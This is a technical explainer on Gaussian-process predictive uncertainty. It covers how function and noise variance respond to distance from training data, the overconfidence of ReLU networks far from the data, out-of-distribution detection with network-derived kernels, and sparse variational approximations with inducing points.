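# Gaussian-process uncertainty in unexplored regions and the effect of variational approximations

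## Gaussian processes and the two parts of their predictive variance

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Researchers use it mainly to predict a number from an input (regression), and also to predict a label (classification). Geostatisticians call GP regression kriging. A GP gives each prediction a value and a variance. The variance should grow as the input moves away from the training data, so that its size indicates how well the data support the prediction.

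Car design shows why this is useful. A full airflow simulation of a new body shape takes a lot of computation, so engineers train a faster model, called a surrogate, on the simulations they already have. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, an NVIDIA study, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate on 3,252 fastbacks, cars whose roofline slopes down to the tail. They then applied it to notchbacks and estates, which were not in the training data. The surrogate still produced pressure fields for estates, but its pressure error was 23.5% larger than on fastbacks. An engineer designing a new estate cannot measure that error without running the simulation the surrogate is meant to replace, so they have only the stated uncertainty to rely on.

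### The prior and its kernel

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define a GP as a collection of random variables of which every finite subset has a joint Gaussian distribution. In regression, the random variables are the function values f(x), one for each possible input x. Two functions determine all of their joint distributions: a mean function, which most users set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the prior covariance between f(x) and f(x′), meaning their covariance before any data are observed.

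The standard example is the squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

The signal variance s² is the prior variance of the function at any input, since k(x, x) = s². The lengthscale ℓ sets how far the input must move before the function value can change much. Two inputs one lengthscale apart have a correlation of about 0.61, and at three lengthscales the correlation is about 0.01, so the function values are nearly independent. With other kernels, the correlation decays differently and the functions can be rougher, but most common kernels have some version of these two parameters.

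The model treats each observation as y = f(x) + ε, where ε is independent Gaussian noise. The variance of this noise, σ², is a third parameter, called the noise variance. The kernel parameters and σ² are together called the hyperparameters.

### The exact posterior

Suppose there are N training inputs, collected in X, with N observations in the vector y. Let K be the N × N matrix that holds the kernel value for every pair of training inputs, and I the identity matrix of the same size. For a new input x, let k(x, X) be the row of N covariances between f(x) and the function values at the training inputs, and k(X, x) the same numbers as a column. Conditioning the prior on the data gives f(x) a Gaussian distribution with mean m(x) and variance v(x):

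m(x) = k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(X, x)

For given hyperparameters, these are exact if the noise is Gaussian. Classification and other models with non-Gaussian likelihoods need an approximation even on small datasets.

The predictive variance at x is the prior variance k(x, x) minus a nonnegative term, the part explained by the data. If f(x) is uncorrelated with every training value, the row k(x, X) is all zeros and the variance stays at its prior level. Garnett (2023), in the chapter *Gaussian Processes* of the textbook *Bayesian Optimization*, works through the case of a single measurement. If the measurement's correlation with f(x) is ρ, the standard deviation of f(x) is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.9 therefore cuts the standard deviation by more than half, while a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only about 13%.

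Two training points that are very close together carry nearly the same information, and the inverse matrix in the middle keeps the formula from counting it twice. The σ² on the diagonal gives less weight to noisy measurements, which explain less of the variance than exact ones would.

The observations y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance, which depends only on the training inputs and the hyperparameters. If the function varies more than expected in one region, the variance there can increase only through changes to the hyperparameters, which apply everywhere. So v(x) measures how well the training inputs cover the neighbourhood of x, as defined by the kernel, and does not record where the model has been wrong.

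### Function variance and total predictive variance

The quantity v(x) is the function variance: the remaining uncertainty about the underlying f at x. A new observation at x also carries noise, and the uncertainty about that observation is the total predictive variance,

v(x) + σ².

Much of the literature calls the first part epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, and the second aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe the same split for GPs, subtracting the variance of the error term from the total variance and treating the difference as epistemic.

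When the noise variance is constant, only the function variance v(x) can signal an unexplored region, meaning a part of the input space with little or no training data. Any rise in the total variance comes from v(x), so sorting inputs by either variance gives the same order. But when the noise is large, the rise can be hard to see. Suppose the noise standard deviation is 1 and the function standard deviation triples from 0.1 to 0.3 as x moves away from the data. The total standard deviation then rises from 1.005 to 1.044, or about 4%, which is too small to notice in the error bars on a plot.

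Total variance is even harder to interpret when noise varies with the input, because it can then rise from either a lack of data or greater noise. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) illustrates this with a two-dimensional function and noisy sensor data. A map of total variance alone makes it difficult to tell whether more data would help in a given region. Separate maps of the two parts show which regions lack data and which are merely noisy.

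The car surrogate is an extreme case, with noise making up nearly all of its predictive variance. It is a GP on top of a neural network, fitted with inducing points (a small set of inputs that summarise the training data), so it does not behave like an exact GP. Its function standard deviation averaged only about 9.6% of the total. At that average, doubling the function standard deviation everywhere would widen the error bars by about 1.4%. Noise is only part of the explanation, because the function standard deviation itself rose by just 3.8% on estates and fell slightly on notchbacks.

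Tangsali and colleagues also tested which variance better separates unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. On a second dataset, airflow around aerofoils at angles of attack outside the training range, function variance scored 0.914 and total variance 0.849. On estates the order reversed, with 0.684 for function variance and 0.719 for the total, though the error ranges were wide and overlapped. The reversal is consistent with the argument about constant noise, because this surrogate has a second small network that predicts a different noise level for each input, and its output happened to help a little with estates. Such help is unreliable, because there is no particular reason for noise levels learned from training data to be high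 where there were no data.

The variance σ² is fitted as noise, but it can come from other sources. The car data, for example, come from deterministic simulations, in which the same shape always gives the same answer, so they contain no measurement noise. The σ² fitted to them absorbs the surrogate's persistent errors.

### Choosing the hyperparameters

How much of the spread goes to noise and how much to the function depends on the hyperparameters, which users rarely know in advance. The usual method picks the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the observed y averaged over all functions in the prior. Its logarithm has a closed form:

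log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (N/2) log 2π

The first term is higher when the observations vary in ways that the prior allows. The determinant term penalises priors that spread their probability widely, such as those with a kernel flexible enough to fit anything. The last term is a constant.

Rasmussen and Williams show how much this choice matters. They drew data from a GP with lengthscale 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They then fitted the same data twice, each time fixing the lengthscale at a wrong value and choosing the other hyperparameters by maximizing the marginal likelihood. At a lengthscale of 0.3, the fitted noise standard deviation dropped to 0.00005, because a rapidly varying function could pass through every point. At a lengthscale of 3, it rose to 0.89, because the fit used a slowly varying function and attributed nearly all the scatter to noise.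 The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true values than at either alternative, which is reassuring, though the data did come from a GP with the assumed kernel.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the common practice of fitting the hyperparameters by maximising the marginal likelihood, then reporting the mean plus or minus two standard deviations as a 95% range. The second step treats the fitted hyperparameters as known, so the variance leaves out any uncertainty about the lengthscale.

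### The cost of exact inference

Both the posterior and the marginal likelihood contain (K + σ²I)⁻¹, and K has N² entries. Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2020) state in *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* that standard implementations need order N³ time and N² memory. The usual algorithm factorises K + σ²I in about N³/6 operations, and a hyperparameter search repeats the factorisation at every step because K changes.

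A robot-arm dataset in Rasmussen and Williams's chapter has 44,484 training cases. Its covariance matrix would hold about two billion numbers, or 16 gigabytes at double precision. They judged the full computation too demanding, so they fitted the hyperparameters on a subset of the data and used an approximation with 4,096 points. Current hardware can manage a matrix of that size, but ten times the data still takes a hundred times the memory and a thousand times the arithmetic.

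In most Bayesian models, people approximate the posterior because they can't write it down exactly. Burt and colleagues point out that the exact GP posterior here has a short formula, but evaluating it often takes too much computation. On a small enough dataset, one can therefore compute both the exact posterior and the approximation and compare them.

### What counts as a wrong variance

An out-of-distribution input is one that is unlikely under the distribution that produced the training inputs. The estates are an example, and the weather that produces a storm stronger than any in the record is roughly another. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a study in which an AI weather model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms. That result applies to storms withheld from training, not to AI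 cyclone forecasts in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which evaluated three recent probabilistic models on 178 cyclones, found that operational AI models improve cyclone forecasts in several respects.

Overconfidence means too little predictive uncertainty, relative to either the truth or the exact posterior. A model is overconfident relative to the truth if its errors are larger than its predictive variance justifies. An approximation is overconfident relative to the exact posterior if its variance is smaller than the exact v(x) for the same hyperparameters. For example, suppose the exact standard deviation at some input is 2, an approximation gives 1.5, and the errors there are typically about 1. The approximation is then overconfident relative to the exact posterior but underconfident relative to the truth. An exact GP can never be overconfident relative to the exact posterior,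 but it can be badly overconfident relative to the truth if its kernel or hyperparameters do not suit the function.

Coverage, the most common test against true values, is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside a stated interval. For a 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, it should be 0.95. The car surrogate's intervals, built from total variance, covered 90.0% of values on fastbacks, 87.5% on notchbacks and 85.5% on estates. They were somewhat overconfident on fastbacks, the body style used for training, and more so on the other two.

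Coverage is an average over inputs, so it depends on which inputs are included. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) makes this explicit by defining coverage relative to the distribution that generates the inputs. There is a good reason to average over inputs. A fixed input has only one true value, and a Gaussian assigns positive density to every value, so no single outcome can refute the prediction. A test needs the frequency of outcomes over many inputs. But rarely visited regions have little effect on that frequency. If 2% of test inputs fall in an unexplored region and every interval there misses, 97% coverage elsewhere still gives overall coverage of about 95%.

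Choosing hyperparameters by maximum marginal likelihood does not guarantee good coverage, even on average. On a standard two-dimensional test function with 150 training points, Pion and Vazquez found that hyperparameters chosen this way gave accurate predictions but poorly calibrated intervals. They also describe a 2021 theorem by Hadji and Szabó, which shows that when the lengthscale of a squared exponential kernel is chosen this way, the coverage of the credible sets can converge to zero for a large class of true functions.

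The other common score is the negative log-likelihood on test data, also called negative log predictive density. For an error e and a stated variance t it is

½ log(2πt) + e²/(2t),

averaged over the test set, and lower is better. For an error of 3, a stated standard deviation of 1 scores 5.42, a standard deviation of 3 scores 2.52, and a standard deviation of 30 scores 4.33. The score thus punishes a variance that is too small and, more gently, one that is too large, whereas coverage alone would reward absurdly wide intervals.

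When the test values are noisy observations, both t and coverage have to be computed from the total predictive variance. A good score on either measure can then be very weak evidence about the function variance. Tangsali and colleagues attribute the width of their surrogate's intervals mainly to the fitted noise term. On their average figures, removing the function variance would have narrowed the intervals by about half a percent, even though it is the only part of the GP's variance that depends on distance from the training data.

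## How exact variance responds to distance from the data

A GP with a single observation is small enough to work through by hand. Take the squared exponential kernel with signal variance 1 and lengthscale 1, a noise variance of 0.01, a prior mean of zero, and one observation y. The matrix K + σ²I is then just the number 1.01, and at distance d from the observation the posterior formulas reduce to

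m = y exp(−d²/2) / 1.01

v = 1 − exp(−d²) / 1.01

For another lengthscale ℓ, d/ℓ takes the place of d. With y = 2, the formulas give:

| Distance | Mean (ℓ = 1) | Function variance (ℓ = 1) | Function variance (ℓ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

With lengthscale 1, the variance rises fastest at a distance of about 0.7 and is within 2% of its maximum at a distance of 2. The mean falls back to zero a little more slowly. Far from the observation, both return to their prior values, so the model predicts as it would with no data. With lengthscale 3, the same changes occur over three times the distance.

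Because of the ceiling, inputs at distances 3 and 300 both get a variance of 1. That value is only the prior's assumption about how much the function varies. If the true function climbs steadily and reaches 10 at some faraway input, the 95% interval there still runs from about −2 to 2.

The variance at a point depends on more than its distance to the nearest observation. If a second observation is added 2 units from the first, the variance is 0.36 halfway between them and 0.63 at 1 unit beyond either end, although all these points are 1 unit from the nearest observation. Points in gaps between observations therefore have lower variance than equally distant points outside the data.

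Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, compare this behaviour to kernel density estimation, a method that estimates how common each input is by placing a small bump on every data point and adding up the bumps. They rewrite the variance as

v(x) = k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ),

where each training input xᵢ contributes a bump with weight βᵢ(x). The first term is constant for a squared exponential kernel, so the variance is roughly a constant minus a density estimate. The comparison is a loose one. They state that the weights are never negative, but with observations at 0 and 1 in the example above, the second weight for a prediction at −1 is about −0.35. The variance is also a poor count of the data. A hundred observations at one input bring it down to 0.0001 instead of 0.01, a negligible difference when the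 ceiling is 1. It is a better guide to whether there are data nearby than to how many there are.

### Kernels without a ceiling

Whether the variance returns to its prior value away from the data depends on the kernel. The squared exponential kernel is stationary, meaning that k(x, x′) depends only on x − x′, so the prior variance is the same everywhere. Its covariance also decays to zero with distance. A periodic kernel is stationary too, but its covariance does not decay. One full period away from an observation, the correlation is 1 again, and the variance is as low as at the observation.

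A simple non-stationary example is the linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, which describes straight lines through the origin with a random slope. After one observation at x = 1 with noise variance 0.01, the function variance is about 0.0099x², which grows without limit, but the mean grows too. If the observed value is y = 2, the mean at x = 10 is 19.8 and the standard deviation is about 1. At x = 100 both are ten times larger. The mean is always about 20 standard deviations from zero, so the function's sign is equally certain at every distance. That is reasonable if the function really is a straight line, but a classifier that uses the sign to choose between two classes will give near-certain predictions arbitrarily far from the data.

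### Confidence of ReLU classifiers far from the data

Many neural networks behave in much the same way. A ReLU network consists of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. It divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is affine (linear plus a constant) on each. A ReLU classifier computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

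*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost every input x, a ReLU network's probability for some class at αx goes to 1 as α goes to infinity. The theorem assumes that the scores in each region l are f(x) = Vₗx + aₗ, with one row of Vₗ for each class, and that no Vₗ has two identical rows. The condition on the rows is mild, since identical rows would mean that two classes' scores differ by the same constant throughout a region.

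The proof follows a ray outward from the origin. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, and there are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in a single region, where every score changes at a constant rate. The class whose score has the highest rate eventually scores highest, and its lead grows in proportion to distance. With two classes, a lead that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance gives 92% confidence after 5 units and 99.3% after 10.

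Hein and colleagues also scaled up images of random noise until trained networks classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median scale factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled images had pixel values too large to be valid, and the theorem applies only to unbounded inputs. But after the images were projected back to the valid range, the networks still classified over 98% of them with more than 95% confidence. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.825 on unscaled noise and 0.949 on its own test images.

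For comparison, they analysed radial basis function networks, whose scores are weighted sums of bumps exp(−γ|x − xᵢ|²) centred on the training inputs. The scores have the same form as a GP mean with a squared exponential kernel. Far from the data, the scores all go to zero, so each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. This happens because the mean returns to zero and doesn't involve the variance.

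Adjusting the outputs of a trained ReLU network cannot remove the problem. Hein and colleagues also trained networks on noise images, penalizing confident predictions near them. This raised the median scale factor from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it stayed at 9.9.

Later work put a probability distribution on the weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied two-class networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights, with mean μ and covariance Σ. If only the last layer is uncertain and φ(x) is the vector of features entering it, a standard approximation gives the confidence as the logistic function of

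|μᵀφ(x)| / √(1 + (π/8) φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x)).

Along a ray, the numerator and the square root both grow at most linearly, as in the linear-kernel example, so the confidence approaches a limit below 1. This limit is at most the logistic function of ‖μ‖ / √((π/8)λ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The bound can be weak; for ‖μ‖ = 5 and λ = 1, it is 0.9997. A wider prior on the weights lowers confidence far from the data but also makes predictions near the data less confident than they should be.

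The standard deviation must grow faster than the mean to bring the limit down to an even split between the classes. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, achieved this by adding a GP to the trained network. The GP's kernel comes from a model with infinitely many ReLU features spread along each input axis. In one dimension, the GP's prior variance is proportional to |x|³, so the standard deviation grows like |x|^1.5, while the network's mean grows linearly. Kristiadi et al. centre the data at the origin, where the added variance is negligible, so predictions near the origin barely change.

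*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several other uncertainty measures, including ones computed from multiple ReLU networks, also converge to fixed values far from the data. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) added an extra "unfamiliar" class whose score uses the squares of the features. The squares grow faster than the features, so far enough from the data this class has the highest score in almost every direction. They also point out that layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a network, keeps the scores bounded, so the confidence cannot approach 1. Bounded scores can still produce very high confidence, since with two classes a lead of 10 gives 99.995%.

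*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a related theorem by Xu and colleagues. Along any direction from the origin, a trained ReLU network converges to a linear function, so it can extrapolate a linear target if its training data is diverse enough, but it fails on most nonlinear targets. The paper also notes that people often overstate the scope of these results, which are about ReLU networks. Other activation functions need separate analysis.

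### Errors that distance does not reveal

A GP with a squared exponential kernel avoids this runaway confidence, but its exact posterior also has limitations. The variance formula does not include the observed outputs, so with the hyperparameters fixed, changing the observation in the first example from 2 to 200 would not change either variance column of the table.

A measurement that contradicts an earlier one at the same input still lowers the function variance. Suppose the first measurement gives 2 and the second gives −2. The function variance there drops from 0.010 to 0.005, because it depends on how many measurements were taken at that input but not on their values. Under the assumed noise, the difference between two readings at the same input has a standard deviation of 0.14, but these readings differ by 4. The marginal likelihood therefore falls sharply, and refitting the hyperparameters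 would raise σ².

The variance also stays low when the relation between inputs and outputs changes after training, for example because a sensor has drifted or a factory has switched suppliers. The errors grow, but the inputs are still close to the training data, so the variance doesn't rise. Detecting the change requires comparing new outputs with the predictions.

A wrong lengthscale makes the variance rise at the wrong distance from the data. Suppose the true function comes from a GP with lengthscale 1 and the model uses 3, with everything else as in the first example. At distance 2, the model's variance is 0.37 and its mean is 0.79y, when the correct mean is 0.13y. The squared error, averaged over functions and noise, is 1.42, nearly four times the model's variance, and a 95% interval for the function covers the true value only 68% of the time. The opposite mistake mostly makes the variance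 too large. If the true lengthscale is 3 and the model uses 1, the model's variance at distance 1 is 0.64 and the average squared error is 0.23.

A function that varies quickly in one region and slowly in another has no single correct lengthscale. Approximate training can bias the fitted lengthscale further.

In high dimensions, distance becomes less informative. Suppose two inputs have D independent coordinates, each drawn from a standard Gaussian. The squared distance between them has mean 2D and standard deviation √(8D), so its relative spread is √(2/D). This spread is 100% for D = 2 and about 5% for D = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. When D is this large, almost all pairs are about equally far apart. If the lengthscale is much shorter than this common distance, every new input gets a variance close to the prior variance, whether or not it resembles the training data. With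 a much longer lengthscale, every input gets a low variance.

Real images are less extreme because their pixels are correlated, but D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, found the same difficulty on MNIST. Some out-of-distribution images were closer to the training images, pixel by pixel, than some test digits, so no lengthscale can give those digits lower variance than all of the out-of-distribution images.

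### Kernels from infinitely wide networks

In 2021, a workshop paper by Henning and colleagues and a longer paper by D'Angelo and Henning examined whether Bayesian neural networks have high variance on unfamiliar inputs. These networks have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single fitted value for each. This distribution usually has to be approximated, so a bad result could come from the approximation. To rule that out, both papers used a known limit. If the weights have independent zero-mean Gaussian priors with variances inversely proportional to layer width, the prior over functions converges to a GP as the layers become infinitely wide. The GP's kernel depends on the number of layers and the activation function, and for regression the posterior can be computed exactly.

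Both studies tested kernels from ReLU, error-function (erf), hyperbolic tangent and radial basis function networks, and compared them with a squared exponential kernel of lengthscale 1. The longer paper also tested kernels from networks with cosine activations. The two datasets were small and two-dimensional. One had 20 points from two Gaussian clusters centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and the other had 50 points on two concentric rings, with radii of 3 to 4 and 8 to 9. The noise variance was 0.02.

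With the squared exponential kernel, the function variance was low around the data and high elsewhere, including at the centre of the rings and in the gap between them. With the ReLU kernel, it was low in some places with no data and was not distinctly higher at the centre or in the gap. Every network kernel still fitted the two-cluster task well. To check whether the result held only at infinite width, the researchers also sampled the weights of finite networks by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method. Even at moderate widths, the variance looked much like that of the corresponding GP.

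Henning and colleagues give two reasons why the density comparison fails for the ReLU kernel. The prior variance k(x, x) is not constant, and the covariance between two inputs is not a function of the distance between them. Both are easy to see in the formula for one hidden layer. With weight and bias variances of 1 and two-dimensional inputs, define k₀(x, x′) = 1 + xᵀx′/2. The kernel is

k(x, x′) = 1 + (1/2π) √(k₀(x, x) k₀(x′, x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

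where cos θ = k₀(x, x′) / √(k₀(x, x) k₀(x′, x′)).

The correlation between the cluster centre (2, 2) and (2, −2), which is 4 units away, is 0.59. The correlation between (2, 2) and (20, 20) is higher, at 0.82, even though they are more than 25 units apart, because both points lie in the same direction from the origin. An observation at (2, 2) therefore explains a larger share of the prior variance at the more distant point. The prior variance is 1.5 + |x|²/4, so it rises from a minimum of 1.5 at the origin, the empty centre of the rings, to about 20 on the outer ring.

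This kernel still gives very large inputs a high variance in absolute terms. By the same formula, the prior variance at (20, 20) is 201.5, and about 68 of it remains after one observation at (2, 2), compared with 0.02 at the observation. The more serious failures are in gaps in the data and near the origin, where the inputs are ordinary in size but unlike the training data.

### How far a better kernel helps

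One reply is that the fault lies in the kernel, not in GPs or Bayesian inference. Conditioning on data gives whatever variance the prior implies, so the remedy is a prior whose correlations decay with distance. The studies' two-dimensional results support this. The cosine network's kernel is close to a squared exponential except near the origin, and its variance was high away from the data, as intended. The radial basis function network also worked, but only at moderate distances. Its kernel is a squared exponential multiplied by a factor that shrinks as inputs move away from the origin, so the prior variance also falls and becomes a weaker sign that an input is far from the data. A wider prior on the centres of the network's basis functions moves this decline further out.

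Exact variance responds more weakly to distance from the data when the inputs are images. D'Angelo and Henning split MNIST into five tasks of two digits each and trained exact GPs on 1,000 images per task, treating the two labels as the numbers −1 and 1. They used AUROC to measure how well the function standard deviation separated test images of those two digits from unfamiliar images, which showed either the other eight digits or clothing from FashionMNIST.

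| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Error function, one hidden layer | 98.8% | 0.884 | 0.996 |

The ReLU kernel, which did badly on the rings, matched the squared exponential on other digits and was slightly ahead on clothing. The standard deviation across the five tasks was about 0.06 for other digits at the two longer lengthscales, so small differences there are not meaningful. Still, a kernel that decays with distance had no advantage here. The ReLU kernel may have done well on clothing because clothing fills more of the frame than a digit does, which gives the pixel vector a larger norm and so raises the prior variance. If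 so, the variance would reflect brightness more than unfamiliar content. D'Angelo and Henning also searched two-dimensional slices of the image space for the inputs with the lowest variance, and for the ReLU kernel these inputs barely resembled digits.

A kernel that decays with distance needs a sensible measure of distance, and pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor one for images. Researchers often measure distance between features computed by a neural network instead.

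*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) reports more favourable results for Bayesian networks, though with variational approximations instead of exact GPs. With 1,000 MNIST training images, the entropy of the Bayesian network's averaged prediction separated digits from four unfamiliar datasets with a mean AUROC of 0.918. An ordinary network scored 0.733 on the same measure. Part of that gap may come from the Bayesian network being a better classifier, since its accuracy was 95.2% and the ordinary network's was 88.3%. On CIFAR-10, where both started from pretrained weights and had similar accuracy, the Bayesian network scored 0.912 and the ordinary network 0.905.

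Raina and Schmah's results also varied with the prior. They computed mutual information, which isolates the part of the uncertainty that comes from the weights and is therefore the closest counterpart to function variance. Its mean AUROC was 0.904 on MNIST, with a mixture of two Gaussians as the prior for each weight, and 0.687 on CIFAR-10, with a single Gaussian. They attribute the drop to the simpler prior, but the two experiments also differed in dataset, architecture and pretraining, so they do not isolate the effect of the prior.

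A kernel can also suit the function well and still produce low variance far from the data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted 35 noisy observations of a sine wave with a squared exponential kernel and with a periodic one. The periodic kernel had the lower test error (0.014 against 0.029) and the higher log marginal likelihood (−23.5 against −27.6), which is the usual criterion for choosing a kernel. However, its variance stays low far outside the data. They present this as a trade-off between predicting well and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

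Whether the low variance is a fault depends on what it is used for. If the function repeats forever, the periodic model's predictions far from the data are accurate and its small variance is correct, even though the inputs are out of distribution. If the function stops repeating just past the last observation, the model is badly overconfident. The training data are the same in both cases. The marginal likelihood depends only on covariances between training inputs, so it is the same for two kernels that agree there and differ elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning give a similar example with a finite network. They fitted the same one-dimensional data under two different priors on the weights, and both fits matched the data well but had very different variances outside it.

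## How inducing points and variational inference approximate the posterior

D'Angelo and Henning used 1,000 training images for each exact posterior they computed on MNIST. With a million images, the covariance matrix would hold 10¹² numbers, or 8 terabytes at double precision. For datasets of that size, most users fit an approximation based on inducing points, which are M inputs whose function values summarise the training data, with M much smaller than the number of training points N.

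The inducing points need not be training inputs, and methods differ in how they place and use them. *Variational Learning of Inducing Variables in Sparse Gaussian Processes* (Titsias, 2009) uses variational inference, which searches a manageable family of distributions for the member closest to the exact posterior. This method is now usually called SGPR (sparse GP regression), though some papers call it VFE (variational free energy).

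### Building the approximation

Let Z be the inducing points, u the function values there, and f the function values at the N training inputs. Under the prior, f and u are jointly Gaussian. If u were known, f would have a Gaussian distribution p(f|u) with

mean: k(X, Z) k(Z, Z)⁻¹ u

covariance: K − Q, where Q = k(X, Z) k(Z, Z)⁻¹ k(Z, X)

Here k(Z, Z) is the M × M matrix of kernel values between inducing points, and k(X, Z) is the N × M matrix of kernel values between training inputs and inducing points. These are the ordinary GP regression formulas, with u treated as noise-free observations. Q is the part of the prior covariance that u accounts for, and K − Q is the remainder.

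Adding u does not change the model, because averaging p(f|u) over the prior for u gives back the original prior for f, wherever the inducing points are.

The exact posterior over both sets of values is p(f|u, y) p(u|y). SGPR makes two replacements. It drops y from p(f|u, y), leaving the prior conditional p(f|u), and it replaces p(u|y) with a Gaussian q(u) that has mean m and covariance S. The result is

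q(f, u) = p(f|u) q(u).

The observations can now affect f only through u. The approximation loses no information if u determines f completely, as it does when there is an inducing point at every training input. Otherwise, it loses any information in the data about f that u cannot represent.

### The evidence lower bound

The natural measure of error is the KL divergence from q(f, u) to the exact posterior. Computing it directly would require the log marginal likelihood log p(y), which is the expensive quantity that the approximation is meant to avoid. But for any q,

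log p(y) = ELBO + KL divergence,

where the ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is the average under q of

log [ p(y|f) p(f|u) p(u) / (p(f|u) q(u)) ].

A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(y). With fixed hyperparameters, log p(y) does not depend on Z, m or S, so any change to them that raises the ELBO lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

The factor p(f|u) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. This is the practical reason for keeping the prior conditional, since its density contains the inverse of an N × N matrix. What remains is

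ELBO = E[log p(y|f)] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u)),

where E is the average under q. The average log-likelihood rewards functions that fit the observations, and the KL term penalises moving q(u) away from the prior.

With Gaussian noise, the average over f has a closed form. For a given u, let aᵢ be the mean of f(xᵢ) at training input xᵢ. The variance of f(xᵢ) is the i-th diagonal entry of K − Q, so the average of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² is (yᵢ − aᵢ)² plus that entry. Substituting this into the Gaussian log-likelihood and summing over the training set gives the log-likelihood of y with f equal to a, minus tr(K − Q)/(2σ²), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

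The trace does not depend on q(u). The rest of the ELBO is the bound for a simpler model, in which y equals a plus noise and a is a linear function of the M unknowns in u. The best q(u) is that model's exact posterior, which is Gaussian, and at that q(u) the bound equals the simpler model's log marginal likelihood. Since a has prior covariance Q, the result is

ELBO = −½ yᵀ(Q + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(Q + σ²I) − (N/2) log 2π − tr(K − Q)/2σ²

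Apart from the trace, this is the exact log marginal likelihood with Q in place of K. Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2016), in *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*, call the term with y the data fit and the determinant term the complexity penalty. Both work as they do in the exact model. The trace term is the sum of the prior variance that u leaves unexplained at each training input, divided by twice the noise variance. It doesn't involve y, so the inducing points have to account for the function's covariance at the training inputs as well as fit the observations.

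A two-point example shows how much the trace term matters. It uses a squared exponential kernel with signal variance 1 and lengthscale 1, a noise variance of 0.01, and observations of 2 at both x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. The exact log marginal likelihood is −4.10. With a single inducing point at 0, the terms other than the trace add up to −2.31, which is higher than the exact value, so they are not a lower bound without it. Conditioning on u leaves a variance of 0.22 at each observation, so the trace term subtracts 22.12 and brings the ELBO to −24.43. The KL divergence is the difference between the exact value and the ELBO, 20.33. Two inducing points, one at each observation, would raise the ELBO to the exact value of −4.10.

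The bound can be very tight with far fewer inducing points than observations. In *Variational Model Selection for Sparse Gaussian Process Regression*, an extended version of the 2009 paper, Titsias fitted 200 one-dimensional observations with 15 inducing points, choosing the hyperparameters at the same time. The maximised ELBO was −55.5708, compared with −55.5647 for the maximised exact log marginal likelihood. The predictions were almost identical to those of the exact GP.

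### The best q(u) and what it costs

For given inducing points and hyperparameters, the best q(u) has

m = σ⁻² k(Z, Z) Σ k(Z, X) y

S = k(Z, Z) Σ k(Z, Z)

Σ = (k(Z, Z) + σ⁻² k(Z, X) k(X, Z))⁻¹

As in the exact posterior, the observations y directly affect the mean but not the covariance S. They can still affect S indirectly, because users normally choose Z and the hyperparameters by maximising the ELBO, which depends on y.

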